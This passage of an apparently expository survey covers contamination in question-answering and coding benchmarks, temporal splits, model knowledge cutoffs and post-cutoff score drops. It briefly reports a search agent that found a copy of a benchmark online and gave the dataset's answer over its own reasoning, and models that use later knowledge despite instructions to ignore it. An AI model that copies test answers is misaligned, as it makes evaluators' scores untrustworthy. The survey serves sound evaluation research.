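Liška and colleagues then compared a stale model, trained on news articles up to the end of 2019, with a retrained model, trained on articles up to the end of 2020. Both then learned to answer questions from the same 2007–2019 training set. The open-book systems could search the 2020 articles in either case, so only their answer-writing component was stale or retrained. The table gives exact match scores on the machine-written test questions.

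| System | Recent, stale | Recent, retrained | Past, stale | Past, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 7.4 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Open-book, similar to RAG | 22.1 | 24.9 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| Open-book, Fusion-in-Decoder | 43.5 | 44.2 | 35.7 | 37.7 |

Training on the 2020 articles raised the closed-book score on recent questions by 4.5 points and lowered it slightly on past ones. The open-book systems gained less on recent questions because they could already retrieve the news. None of the models had trained on 2020 questions, so these gains come from the news articles and not from seeing test questions in training.

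The stale closed-book model's score of 7.4 on recent questions is more surprising. It was trained on nothing from 2020, yet it scored 62% as high as the model that was. Some of its correct answers must be guesses, since a model can often guess which politician or country a question is about. Others probably come from old facts that a 2020 article repeated. In both cases, a model with older knowledge could answer questions drawn from later articles.

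About 6% of the reference answers in StreamingQA's test sets also appear among the training answers. In the three randomly split datasets that Lewis and colleagues audited, 58% to 72% of test questions shared an answer with the training set. Because the first figure is a percentage of answers and the second is a percentage of questions, the difference between them can't simply be attributed to the date boundary.

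The 6% is a share of reference answers, and most StreamingQA questions have three of them. If the figure counts every reference, as many as 18% of the questions could have a match. If it counts each distinct answer once, the share of questions could be even higher, because the most common answers are the most likely to appear in both sets. Liška and colleagues also report that 23% of training questions have an answer that is also a test reference, which suggests that a few common answers account for many of the matches.

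The types of answer also differ. About 41% of the answers to the human-written test questions are phrases, and annotators added reference answers in their own words, which seldom match another answer exactly. TriviaQA lists many aliases for its answers, which makes matches much easier to find. People who write questions from an article pick out its details, whereas the public keeps searching for the same popular facts.

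The 6% answer overlap in StreamingQA doesn't show that the overlap would have been any higher without the date boundary. To measure the boundary's effect, someone could pool the dataset's machine-written questions, divide them at random into sets of the original sizes, and count shared answers in the same way. The 6% also covers only answers, so it doesn't measure how many questions from 2020 paraphrase earlier ones.

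### The same data split both ways

Li and colleagues compared random and temporal splits on the same kind of data. They took one solution from each training problem, more than 13,000 programs in all, and ran every program on each development problem. A problem counted as solved if any program passed its tests. This copying solved 4.1% of the problems under a random split and none under the temporal split.

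They also tried a one-billion-parameter model, pretrained on GitHub but not fine-tuned on competition problems, and gave it about 13,000 attempts at each problem. It solved 0.8% of the problems under the random split and again none under the temporal split. Competitors often post their solutions online, so GitHub may well have contained solutions to the older problems that a random split puts in the development set.

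If the random development set was about as large as the temporal one, 4.1% is only about five problems and 0.8% is one. Copying is also unlikely to work in programming, since a program written for one problem rarely passes the tests of another. Copying did far better on Natural Questions, so a better split could lower its score there by much more.

Xue, Guesmi and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison using financial news in *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP*. They trained models to predict from an article whether a share price would rise or fall the next day. Their chronological split had 21,654 training articles from before April 2025 and 17,279 test articles from June 2025 onwards. They compared it with ten random splits that had training and test sets of the same sizes. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

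| Model | Random split | Chronological split | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted decision trees, words in the title | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.9 |
| FinBERT (a language model for finance) with fixed embeddings and a linear classifier | 0.068 | 0.060 | 1.1 |
| Random forest of decision trees, words and numerical features | 0.157 | 0.032 | 4.9 |
| Gradient-boosted decision trees, words and numerical features | 0.076 | 0.012 | 6.5 |

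The ratios look large partly because the chronological scores are close to zero. On another news collection, a random forest had a ratio of 28.9 because its chronological score was only 0.001. Xue and colleagues consider the difference between the scores easier to interpret.

Their results also show why the splits need to be the same size. When they fine-tuned all of FinBERT, it first scored 0.174 on random splits and 0.064 on the chronological one, a ratio of 2.7. With splits of equal size, the ratio fell to 1.75 and the difference fell from 0.110 to 0.048, so more than half of the apparent effect of dates disappeared.

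Size also matters when researchers test a model on several successive periods, because the model for the earliest period has little data to train on. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) dealt with this for tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) by shuffling the rows and testing on sets of exactly the same sizes. On 14 datasets with real dates, the shuffled version's AUC was higher by 0.023 on average. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The shuffled version scored higher on only eight of the 14 datasets (57%).

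One dataset, on credit card fraud, may account for much of that average. Its effect was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 in the full data. If the average includes the larger figure, substituting the smaller one reduces it to about 0.015. On 92 sets of currency prices, where Roth expected no effect, the average effect was −0.006. Dates seem to matter where the data change over time, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text.

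Older results on text support the same conclusion. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) tested models on seven language tasks, using new samples of similar text. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven, including the three whose new samples came from a later period. For example, a news classifier made 68% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, and 62% fewer on headlines from the following year.

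None of these four studies tested question answering. We also can't tell from them how much of each gap comes from repeats, because a later test set contains new names and subjects that may be harder even for a system that has memorised nothing. Xue and colleagues list near-duplicate articles as one source of their gap. They also list market conditions, which a model can learn from both halves of the year when the split is random.

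A better experiment on question answering would keep one set of late test questions and change only the training set. The first copy of a system would train on earlier questions. The second would train on the same number of questions, with some of the earlier ones replaced by others from the test period. A third could train on the second set, with all paraphrases of test questions replaced by unrelated questions from the same period. The difference between the second and third copies' scores would be the effect of the paraphrases. StreamingQA's dates would make this experiment possible, although real searches with dates would give a more useful answer.

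### Splits by entity, subject or difficulty

Benchmark builders who have no dates to split by can split questions by subject instead. Saxena, Chakrabarti and Talukdar (2021), in *Question Answering Over Temporal Knowledge Graphs*, did this for CronQuestions, a set of 410,000 questions about dated facts in the database Wikidata. Except for events, such as the Second World War, no person, team or other entity named in a training question appears in a test question. No test question paraphrases a training question either. If a training question asks who was president before Obama, for example, no test question can mention Obama.

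An entity split would remove the Max question, which a question-date split might not. It was practical for CronQuestions because its questions were made by putting names into 654 templates. In a collection of real searches, thousands of questions mention the United States, and all of them would have to go on one side of the split. Holding out a whole subject such as sport, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, has a similar drawback, since a low score might only mean that the system never learned about sport. Neither method removes overlap with pretraining text, which covers nearly every entity and subject.

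Making the test set deliberately unlike the training set doesn't replace new questions either. Søgaard and colleagues tested models on the longest sentences and, separately, on items from a region of the data far from the rest. Scores on the long sentences still overestimated performance on new data for five of the seven tasks, and scores on the distant items did so for four.

### Hidden and renewed test sets

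A hidden test set protects against copying of the benchmark itself. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that publish their questions but keep the answers on a server, and proposals to encrypt the test file so that web crawlers can't collect readable text. Hiding the answers prevents outsiders from checking them or studying a system's errors in detail, and encryption fails if someone leaks the key.

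Hiding the answers to factual questions gives limited protection, since a quiz site may already have published the same question with its answer. It works better when the questions are new and companies promise not to keep the ones sent to their models.

Some benchmarks regularly add new questions, which in effect moves the boundary forward. Chen and colleagues cite LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which renew their items according to when models were trained. They list LiveBench under mathematics, language, coding, reasoning and following instructions, but not under knowledge, so it is of limited use for open-domain question answering. They list LatestEval and AntiLeak-Bench under reading comprehension.

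Renewal is the only one of these methods that keeps up with new models, but small changes in score from one set to the next mean little. StreamingQA has about 2,190 human-written test questions per quarter. A system that gets 40% of them right has a standard error of about 1 point in each quarter, and 1.5 points on the difference between two quarters. A change of 2 points could therefore be chance, even if the new questions were as hard as the old ones. Builders can avoid the problem by rerunning older models on each new set, as long as those models are still available.

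Builders also need to run the paraphrase check on the new questions each time they renew the set. If a new question repeats an old one, such as who voices Max, its new date is its only protection. Old sets remain useful for testing models whose training ended before the sets were released, so builders should keep the date on every question when they add new ones.

### Invented future facts

In *Beyond Known Facts*, Amalvy and Huang (2026) generated 4,209 facts for dates in 2026 instead of waiting for events to happen. They learned patterns, such as how people move between sports teams, from a database of real events up to 2023, and used them to predict what might happen on each day of the year. A language model then wrote a short news item about each prediction. In one, a man named Jacques Jones joins the Belgian football club Westerlo on 11 January.

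The task was to extract the fact and its date from each news item. Systems were scored by F1, which balances facts missed against facts wrongly reported. A system based on language models scored 72.9 on items about real events from 2022 and 70.1 on items about invented events. A simpler system had a wider gap, scoring 67.9 on the real events and 61.9 on the invented ones. To test whether the year itself was a problem, Amalvy and Huang changed only the dates of the real events, to 2026. The simpler system's score fell by 2 points, so about a third of its 6-point gap seems to come from unfamiliar dates.

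These facts only have to be plausible, and most of them are presumably false. That doesn't matter when the system is given the news item. But a closed-book system can't be expected to know that Jacques Jones had joined Westerlo, so the method can't test what a model has learned about the world. An open-book version is possible if the invented articles are among the documents a system can search. It would work only until developers trained on the published dataset, and then someone would have to generate a new one.

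## Checking that the later questions are really new to the model

A chronological split prevents train-test overlap from inflating a pretrained model's score only if the benchmark's builders correctly identify when the model's training data ends and when the tested facts became public. They usually have to rely on the model's developer for the training cutoff and work out when the facts became public themselves. Most mistakes in these dates raise the score above what the model would get on facts absent from its training data.

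| What goes wrong | Effect on the score for later questions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The training data end later than the builders think | Too high | Ask dated questions month by month |
| The model declines to answer about recent dates | Too low | Count refusals separately, or make the model choose |
| A new question asks about an old fact | Too high | Ask it without documents, and look for the answer in older text |
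| A search tool finds a copy of the test | Too high | Keep the retrieved pages and inspect them |
| The model trained past the boundary, with only an instruction to ignore what it learned | Too high | Use a model whose training really ended earlier |

If the training data end earlier than the builders think, the later questions are still new. But some of the questions assumed to be familiar are new too, which makes any comparison between the two groups less clear.

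### What a published cutoff covers

Anthropic publishes two dates for most of its Claude models. *The next generation of Claude Models*, by Anthropic, defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and the training data cutoff as the end of the broader range of data used. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are January and July 2025. A split by date needs to use the later one, because a test set that began in February 2025 would include six months covered by the model's training data.

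A model's reliable knowledge cutoff and the end of its training data are easy to confuse, even on a developer's own pages. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives one date per model and says Claude Sonnet 4.6 was trained on data up to August 2025. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in a table for developers, gives August 2025 as that model's reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end of its training data. Other people's papers are even less reliable. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists "early 2025" for Claude Opus 4.7, whose stated cutoff is January 2026. The mistake didn't affect that paper's test, because its questions were about outcomes from September 2026 onwards, but it would make questions from autumn 2025 seem new to the model when they may not be.

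The table below compares models' stated cutoff dates with estimates from *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on financial facts from successive months. Each estimate is the first month in which a model's accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level. The stated dates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic and its *Claude Opus 5*.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Stated end of training data | Estimate | Release |
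|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 | 15 October 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | None | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | None | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | None | June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | Some data up to 6 August 2026 | June 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
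| Qwen3.8-27B | None | None | March 2026 | 14 August 2026 |

OpenAI's stated cutoff dates are too early to use as a boundary. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is the end of April 2026, but the model did better on questions from May than on later ones, and OpenAI discloses that it collected some of the training data as late as August. The tuning data may be newer than the pretraining data, which would explain why one model has two dates.

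If the dates differ, the latest is the safest boundary. Benchmark builders can use the model's release date if no other date is available, though a company can later update a model on its own servers without changing its name.

### Estimating a cutoff from outside

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates models' cutoffs using questions about the news. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They read every question and kept 1,713, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news broke. They rejected questions such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

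Each tested model answers every question from memory, and a language model grades the answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference. An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average grade changes. It divides the sequence of grades into segments so as to minimise a penalised cost, which for changes in an average is usually

Σ (y_i − ȳ_s)² + βm

Here y_i is the grade on question i, ȳ_s is the average grade in that question's segment, m is the number of breaks and β is the penalty for each break. Adding a break must improve the fit by more than β, so a few unlucky answers in a row don't create one.

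The algorithm found breaks for xAI's Grok-4 on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, which fits the company's stated cutoff of November 2024. When asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 answered November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, about two years before the measured break and nearly three before the date OpenAI states. Asking a model for its cutoff is therefore not a reliable replacement for testing it.

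A measured break shows when a model's knowledge becomes thin, which can be well before its training data end. Claude Sonnet 4 had breaks in February 2023 and December 2024, with average grades of 1.25 before them, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after them. Pęzik and colleagues compared the second break with a stated cutoff of January 2025, but a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists March 2025 as the end of the training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the FinCutBench estimate is five months earlier than the end of the training data. These gaps probably arise because people keep writing about an event for years, so a corpus contains little about its last few months. It could still contain a test question from those months.

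The estimated cutoff also depends on what the questions are about. Meta gives Llama 3.3's cutoff as December 2023, and LLMLagBench puts it at October 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of financial backtesting, found that the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the estimate is March 2026 for market movements but August 2026 for economic and policy news. Anyone using this method should therefore calibrate it with questions like those in the test.

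Li and colleagues have 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They first test whether accuracy declines at all, then fit a curve that stays level, falls in a straight line and levels off again. During the fall, accuracy in month t is

a(t) = a_low + (a_high − a_low)(B − t) / (B − S)

where S is the last month at the high level and B is the first at the low one. They repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 resamples of the questions. GPT-6 Astra's B was within a month of June 2026 every time, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's was that close to June in only 38.5% of resamples. To make sure that the later questions weren't simply harder, they gave them to older Qwen2.5 models that could not have known any of the answers. Those models' accuracy fell by about 4 points over a period in which Astra's fell by 50.

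Refusals make a model seem to know less than it does. LLMLagBench tells models to say they don't know instead of speculating, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last break. Li and colleagues tried their questions from January to September 2026 with and without the option to abstain. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to answer, but when it could abstain it did so 96.4% of the time and got only 3.5% of all the questions right. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so 53.8% corresponds to knowing about 38% of the answers, most of which the test with abstention missed.

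Even a date in the prompt can cause refusals. The standard prompt format for Llama models gives the knowledge cutoff on one line and the current date on another. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), changing the current date lowered Llama models' scores by at least 10 points in 18 combinations of date and benchmark. In those cases, 11% to 52% of outputs contained refusals or remarks about the date.

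Researchers sometimes have to work without a stated cutoff. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests several models on facts that changed after their cutoffs, and also tests GLM-5.3-Flash, which has no published cutoff. Without documents, GLM judged 53.6% of claims about the changed facts correctly, compared with 45.7% to 58.4% for the other models. The similar scores make it unlikely that GLM had trained on most of the changes, but a few leaked facts would barely change the average.

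### New questions about old facts

A correct cutoff doesn't help if a new question tests an old fact. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *AntiLeakBench* to benchmarks that only collect newly published questions. Most plainly, a newly published exam question may be a reprint of an older one, and the collectors rarely check for this.

Wu and colleagues start from facts that have changed. Wikidata stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, often with the dates on which it began and ceased to be true. The procedure has four steps:

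- Group all the facts that share a subject and relation, such as every team Lionel Messi has played for, and sort them by starting date.
- Select any fact that began after the model's cutoff and has a different object from the one before. Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023, so it qualifies for a model whose data end before then. A player's return to an old club does not.
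- Find a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change, and keep it if its summary mentions both subject and object.
- Put the fact into a question template, such as which sports team Messi is a member of, with the article as the supporting document.

In the multiple-choice version, one of the wrong options is the outdated answer. A model that picks it, as with Paris Saint-Germain here, is apparently relying on what it learned in training even though it has been given the new article. Human checkers judged 96.7% of the answers to the simple questions correct.

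Wu and colleagues call the result strictly contamination-free, which goes too far. The method depends on having the right cutoff, and people can learn of a fact before it becomes true. Messi announced in early June 2023 that he was going to Inter Miami, more than five weeks before the start date in Wikidata, so a model trained on text up to the end of June could have known the answer. Similarly, an election winner can be known months before taking office. Benchmark builders can deal with this by leaving a gap of several months after the cutoff, or by searching for the earliest report of each change.

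Many questions about real news also have answers that a model can work out from older information. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers examined between October and December 2025. One claim, that an English town cancelled its New Year's fireworks for the sake of a walrus, goes back to a 2022 event in Scarborough. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a 2028 Senate run. That claim was new, but a model can reject it if it knows that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

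The researchers had six language models write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. Another model extracted the separate pieces of evidence from that article and from the human fact-checkers' one. An algorithm then paired the two sets, using each piece at most once, to make the total similarity as large as possible:

s = (1/n) max Σ f(m, h)

Here n is the number of pieces in the human article, and f is the similarity between a piece m from the model and its partner h. The researchers used one measure of shared wording and two of similar meaning, and counted a claim as potentially contaminated if it passed the threshold on all three. The share of such claims ranged from 17.1% for GPT-5.2 to 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

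Knowing about the walrus is ordinary knowledge rather than contamination, but it matters here because the benchmark is meant to test whether a system can find evidence, and a model that already has the evidence can skip the search. The measure is also rough, since the two meaning-based thresholds agreed with human judgements on only 76% and 82% of a sample of claims. Qwen's developer states no training cutoff, and FinCutBench estimates December 2025 with a wide margin, so the model may have been trained on some of the fact-checks themselves.

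For comparison, He and colleagues ran the same procedure on AVeriTeC, an older fact-checking benchmark whose claims end in October 2020. On the meaning-based measures, average similarity was 6 to 11 points higher for AVeriTeC than for the new claims. Using more recent claims therefore reduced similarity, but by less than one might expect from a five-year gap.

When the models could search the web, all six were 5 to 11 points more accurate on the flagged claims than on the unflagged ones. Including the flagged claims therefore raised overall accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen and by 1.0 to 2.4 points for the others. Some of the gap may exist only because older facts are easier to look up.

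A model can predict some later outcomes without knowing the relevant facts. *BioStudyBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, given only the research questions behind 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff, could largely predict their findings. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini classified 370 of 800 false claims about events after its cutoff as ones it could judge from general knowledge. This is a self-assessment, but it is consistent with the walrus and Senate run examples.

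### Asking without documents

The most direct check is to ask the model every test question without documents and see which ones it answers correctly. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) do this with 3,629 questions about dated events. Of these, 1,827 cover events up to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on them, and 1,802 cover events from November 2024 to April 2026. A model has to abstain if it can't answer, and a question counts as known to that model only if the model answers it correctly.

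The share of earlier events that a model knew about ranged from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 78% for GPT-5.1, so an event's date being before the cutoff is poor evidence that a model knows about it. The models answered few questions about the later events correctly, as expected if the cutoff is accurate.

Lai and Huang's main experiment gives some independent evidence that the later questions are new to GPT-5.1. They showed the models a passage with a false answer and told them to resolve any conflict by giving the answer they believed. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer to 42.7% of the earlier questions and 92.0% of the later ones. The later rate is presumably higher because the model's training data contained little about those events.

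Builders may delete every question that a model answers correctly without documents, but this makes the model's score without documents artificially low on the remaining questions, because they were selected for the model's failure to answer them. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, describes a similar filter, which tested three models on 1,604 questions without documents and flagged those that at least two models got right.

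The filter would also delete many questions that really were new, because models sometimes guess correctly. With four options per question, three models that know nothing and guess independently would produce at least two correct answers on 16% of questions. It is usually better to keep the questions and publish each model's scores with and without documents. A person can then take the questions that a model answered correctly without documents and look for the answers in text from before the cutoff.

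### When a search finds the test

An open-book system can look up the test itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many academic fields), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (advanced science questions). They logged every page the agents retrieved and checked those pages for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

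| Benchmark | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% |

In one case, the agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a 15-point gain on the 3.4% of questions affected raises the total score by about half a point, which is enough to reorder systems with nearly equal scores but not to explain a large lead.

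The half point covers only copies on one site. The answers can also appear in papers, blogs and the quiz pages a benchmark took its questions from. The rate also depends on the search tool, since agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

Han and colleagues also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages had helped, either by repeating the test or by adding legitimate information. But the filter relies on page metadata and may let through pages that have none. *OracleProto* (2026) points out that a page can also keep its old date after an update. A frozen collection of documents avoids both problems. If the system has to use the live web, evaluators can save what it retrieves and search that text for the question and the reference answer together.

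### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model's training data run past the boundary, its knowledge of later events still affects its answers, even when a researcher tells it to answer as though it were an earlier date. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, the share of events whose outcome GPT-5 reported knowing fell from 39% to 1% when it was told to answer as of a past date, but its accuracy barely changed. A researcher who trusted those reports would have mistaken remembered facts for successful predictions.

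Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, measured how often such knowledge leaks into answers. For a question about a single event, they counted a leak when the model gave a correct answer that became available only after the date given in the instructions. For a longer text, they measured the share of separate claims that depended on later facts. For example, when asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, models mentioned Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company.

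The amount of leakage depended on details of the prompt that should make no difference. Telling a model to use only information from before 1 May 2009 worked better than telling it to assume that today is 1 May 2009. Either instruction worked better before the question than after it. Stronger commercial models did not leak less, apparently because they retain more of the information they are told to ignore.

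Ding and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models to recognise answers that break a date limit. This reduced average leakage by 41.9 percentage points in the smaller model and 37.8 in the larger, so leakage before that training must have been at least that high. Their definition also counts lucky guesses as leaks, so some of the leakage may not come from memory. But at these rates, instructing a model to observe a date limit cannot replace using a model whose training stopped at that date.

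### How many questions are left, and for how long

Each of these checks removes questions, which makes scores less precise. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, so at 50% accuracy it is 9.8 points with 100 questions and 3.1 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. He and colleagues removed every claim that any of the three measures flagged for any of the six models, which left 154 of their 901 claims. Accuracy on those 154 has a margin of about 8 points, so the ranking of the models on them is not very reliable.

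Fewer new questions are available for testing a model with a later training cutoff. At the beginning of December 2026, a test of Claude Opus 4.6 could use events from the 15 months after its training data ended. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September (Anthropic, 2026), has a stated cutoff of June 2026 in Anthropic's *Models overview*, which left five months. At seven questions a week, the rate in LLMLagBench, that makes about 450 questions for the older model and 150 for the newer, with margins of error of roughly 5 and 8 points. Claude Opus 5 came out less than eight weeks after the end of its last training month, so the same rate would have produced about 54 questions by its release day, with a margin of error of 13 points.

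Benchmark builders can write more questions per week, but questions about the same event are not independent. A model that knows who won an election probably also knows who lost, so an evaluator learns much less from ten questions on one election than from ten on different subjects. A margin of error calculated from the number of questions alone is therefore too small.

A fair comparison of several models can only use questions from after the latest of their training cutoffs, which shortens the period further. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared models on programming contests held after all of their training cutoffs.

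Every such test set also goes out of date as new models are trained on more recent data. FutureBench appeared in November 2026, and its later questions run to April of that year. Claude Opus 5, which had by then been on sale for more than three months, was trained on data up to May, so the whole set predates that model's training cutoff. Lai and Huang expect this and recommend reporting results on old and new sets separately, and repeating the check without documents for each new model.

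## Interpreting a drop in scores after the training cutoff

Benchmark builders use a model's training cutoff in two ways. As a defence, they score the model only on questions from after the cutoff, so that contamination can't raise the score. They also test for contamination with a before-and-after comparison, in which they score the model on questions from both sides of the cutoff and treat a lower score on the later ones as evidence of contamination.

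Recent criticism of splitting data by date applies to its use as a test for contamination, not as a defence against it. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions from before the cutoff right and 58% of later ones. If the cutoff is correct, 58% is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new questions of that kind, even if it trained on the earlier ones. The 12-point difference is much harder to interpret, because contamination is only one of several possible causes.

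### The early evidence

The comparison first became popular with programming problems because contest sites publish new, dated problems every week. In March 2023, Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones.

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, turned this observation into a proper study. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a stated cutoff of September 2021, on Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and on mathematical puzzles from Project Euler. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on problems with many copies online, but only on those published before the cutoff. They fitted a regression that amounts to

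log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × difficulty + b₂ × log(GitHub mentions)

where p is the chance of passing a test case, and the coefficients can differ before and after the cutoff. The table gives e to the power b₂, the factor by which the odds p / (1 − p) change for each unit of the logarithm. A value of 1 means that copies make no difference.

| Model and site | Problems before, after | Odds ratio before (95% interval) | Odds ratio after (95% interval) |
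|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Codeforces | 6,738, 1,378 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Codeforces | 6,738, 1,378 | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| GPT-4, Project Euler | 765, 72 | 1.478 (1.206 to 1.749) | No problems solved |

For GPT-4 on Codeforces, the intervals before and after the cutoff are well apart. This is better evidence of overlap than a drop in scores alone, because harder new problems would not explain why copies on GitHub stop mattering at the cutoff. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the intervals overlap, so the contrast is weak. The effect is also small. If GPT-4 passes half the test cases, an increase of one unit in the GitHub measure raises that to 51.1%.

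Other results from the study fit memorisation less well. Neither model was better at recalling the titles of problems with many copies, and both were worse at recalling their subject tags. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy the tags along with the problem. They also acknowledge that some unknown factor could affect both how often people copy a problem and how well a model solves it. An obvious candidate is whether the problem is a classic with a standard solution, since a model could learn the method from many other places.

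For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from the sites LeetCode and AtCoder. They ranked models only on the 349 problems published since September 2023, to guard against overlap, and plotted each model's score by month to test for it. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, which matches its stated cutoff.

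Two comparisons make contamination a plausible explanation for these drops. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level over the same months, so the change was specific to LeetCode. Several other models, including GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 family, had no comparable drop on the LeetCode problems, though they should have if the problems had simply become harder. DeepSeek's own researchers had noticed that their models did better on the July and August contests, and had raised the possibility of contamination.

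The smaller drops are less convincing. The 235 LeetCode problems span 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a monthly score can have a standard error of up to 12 points. DeepSeek's fall is far too large to be chance, but Codestral's is borderline. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Even if those figures cover all 511 problems, the difference has a standard error of up to about 4 points, which is about half the drop.

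### Harder questions, a changed world and recency

Scores can fall because the later questions are harder. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) reports a test of six models on 256 LeetCode problems published after July 2024. The scores of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Max rose and fell together from month to month, which the paper attributes mainly to changing difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 solved 94% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones, so even replacing easy problems with hard ones in a tenth of the set would lower its score by about 5 points.

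A closed-book system's score on factual questions should drop after its training cutoff even if no test question has leaked, because the world changes and the system has not read about the changes. *TiEBe* (2025) reports that models' accuracy on questions about notable world events was stable for events from 2015 to 2022, then fell for those from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused to answer more often for the later events. The models' cutoffs ranged from 2023 to August 2024, so they could not have read about many of these events.

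Wu and colleagues interpret a drop in scores after the training cutoff on AntiLeakBench, their benchmark of recently changed facts, as a sign that contamination had inflated the earlier scores. The models were given an article containing the answer, so not knowing the latest news cannot fully explain the drop. But a model that already knows which club Messi plays for can more easily pick the name out of an article, and it may have learned that legitimately from ordinary news reports. Some models' scores also began to fall shortly before their cutoffs, a period for which training data are thin.

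Scores can fall after the training cutoff without any contamination because of recency, meaning that a model is legitimately better at questions about periods near its cutoff. The further a question lies beyond the cutoff, the less of the relevant background the training data covers, so the score can decline steadily. In StreamingQA, for example, stale models did worse on recent news than retrained ones.

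The pattern varies from one set of models to another. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news, and all of them declined faster from about September 2021, even though that was specifically GPT-3.5's cutoff. The paper suggests that training collections contain too much text from before that date, partly because many websites later blocked the programs that collect it. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), accuracy on events before the cutoff fell as the events became more recent. Correcting for recency therefore requires measuring its effect for the particular model and questions.

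### The same papers, with and without a drop

Whether a drop appears can also depend on how the questions are worded. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) started from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions based on theorems in the papers, each needing more than five steps of reasoning. People then rejected 47 of the questions, leaving 1,643.

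Eight models from four developers answered these questions. Each model's training cutoff fell inside the 26 months, with at least six months on either side. On average, the models scored 2.19 percentage points higher on questions dated after their cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. In physics, all eight scored higher on the later questions, by between 0.4 and 5.9 points.

This interval is too narrow, because it treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent. The models answered the same questions, so if the later questions happened to be easier, all the models' scores would rise together. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle, and suggest that the growing number of papers may include more trivial ones. Easier questions could also hide a real drop.

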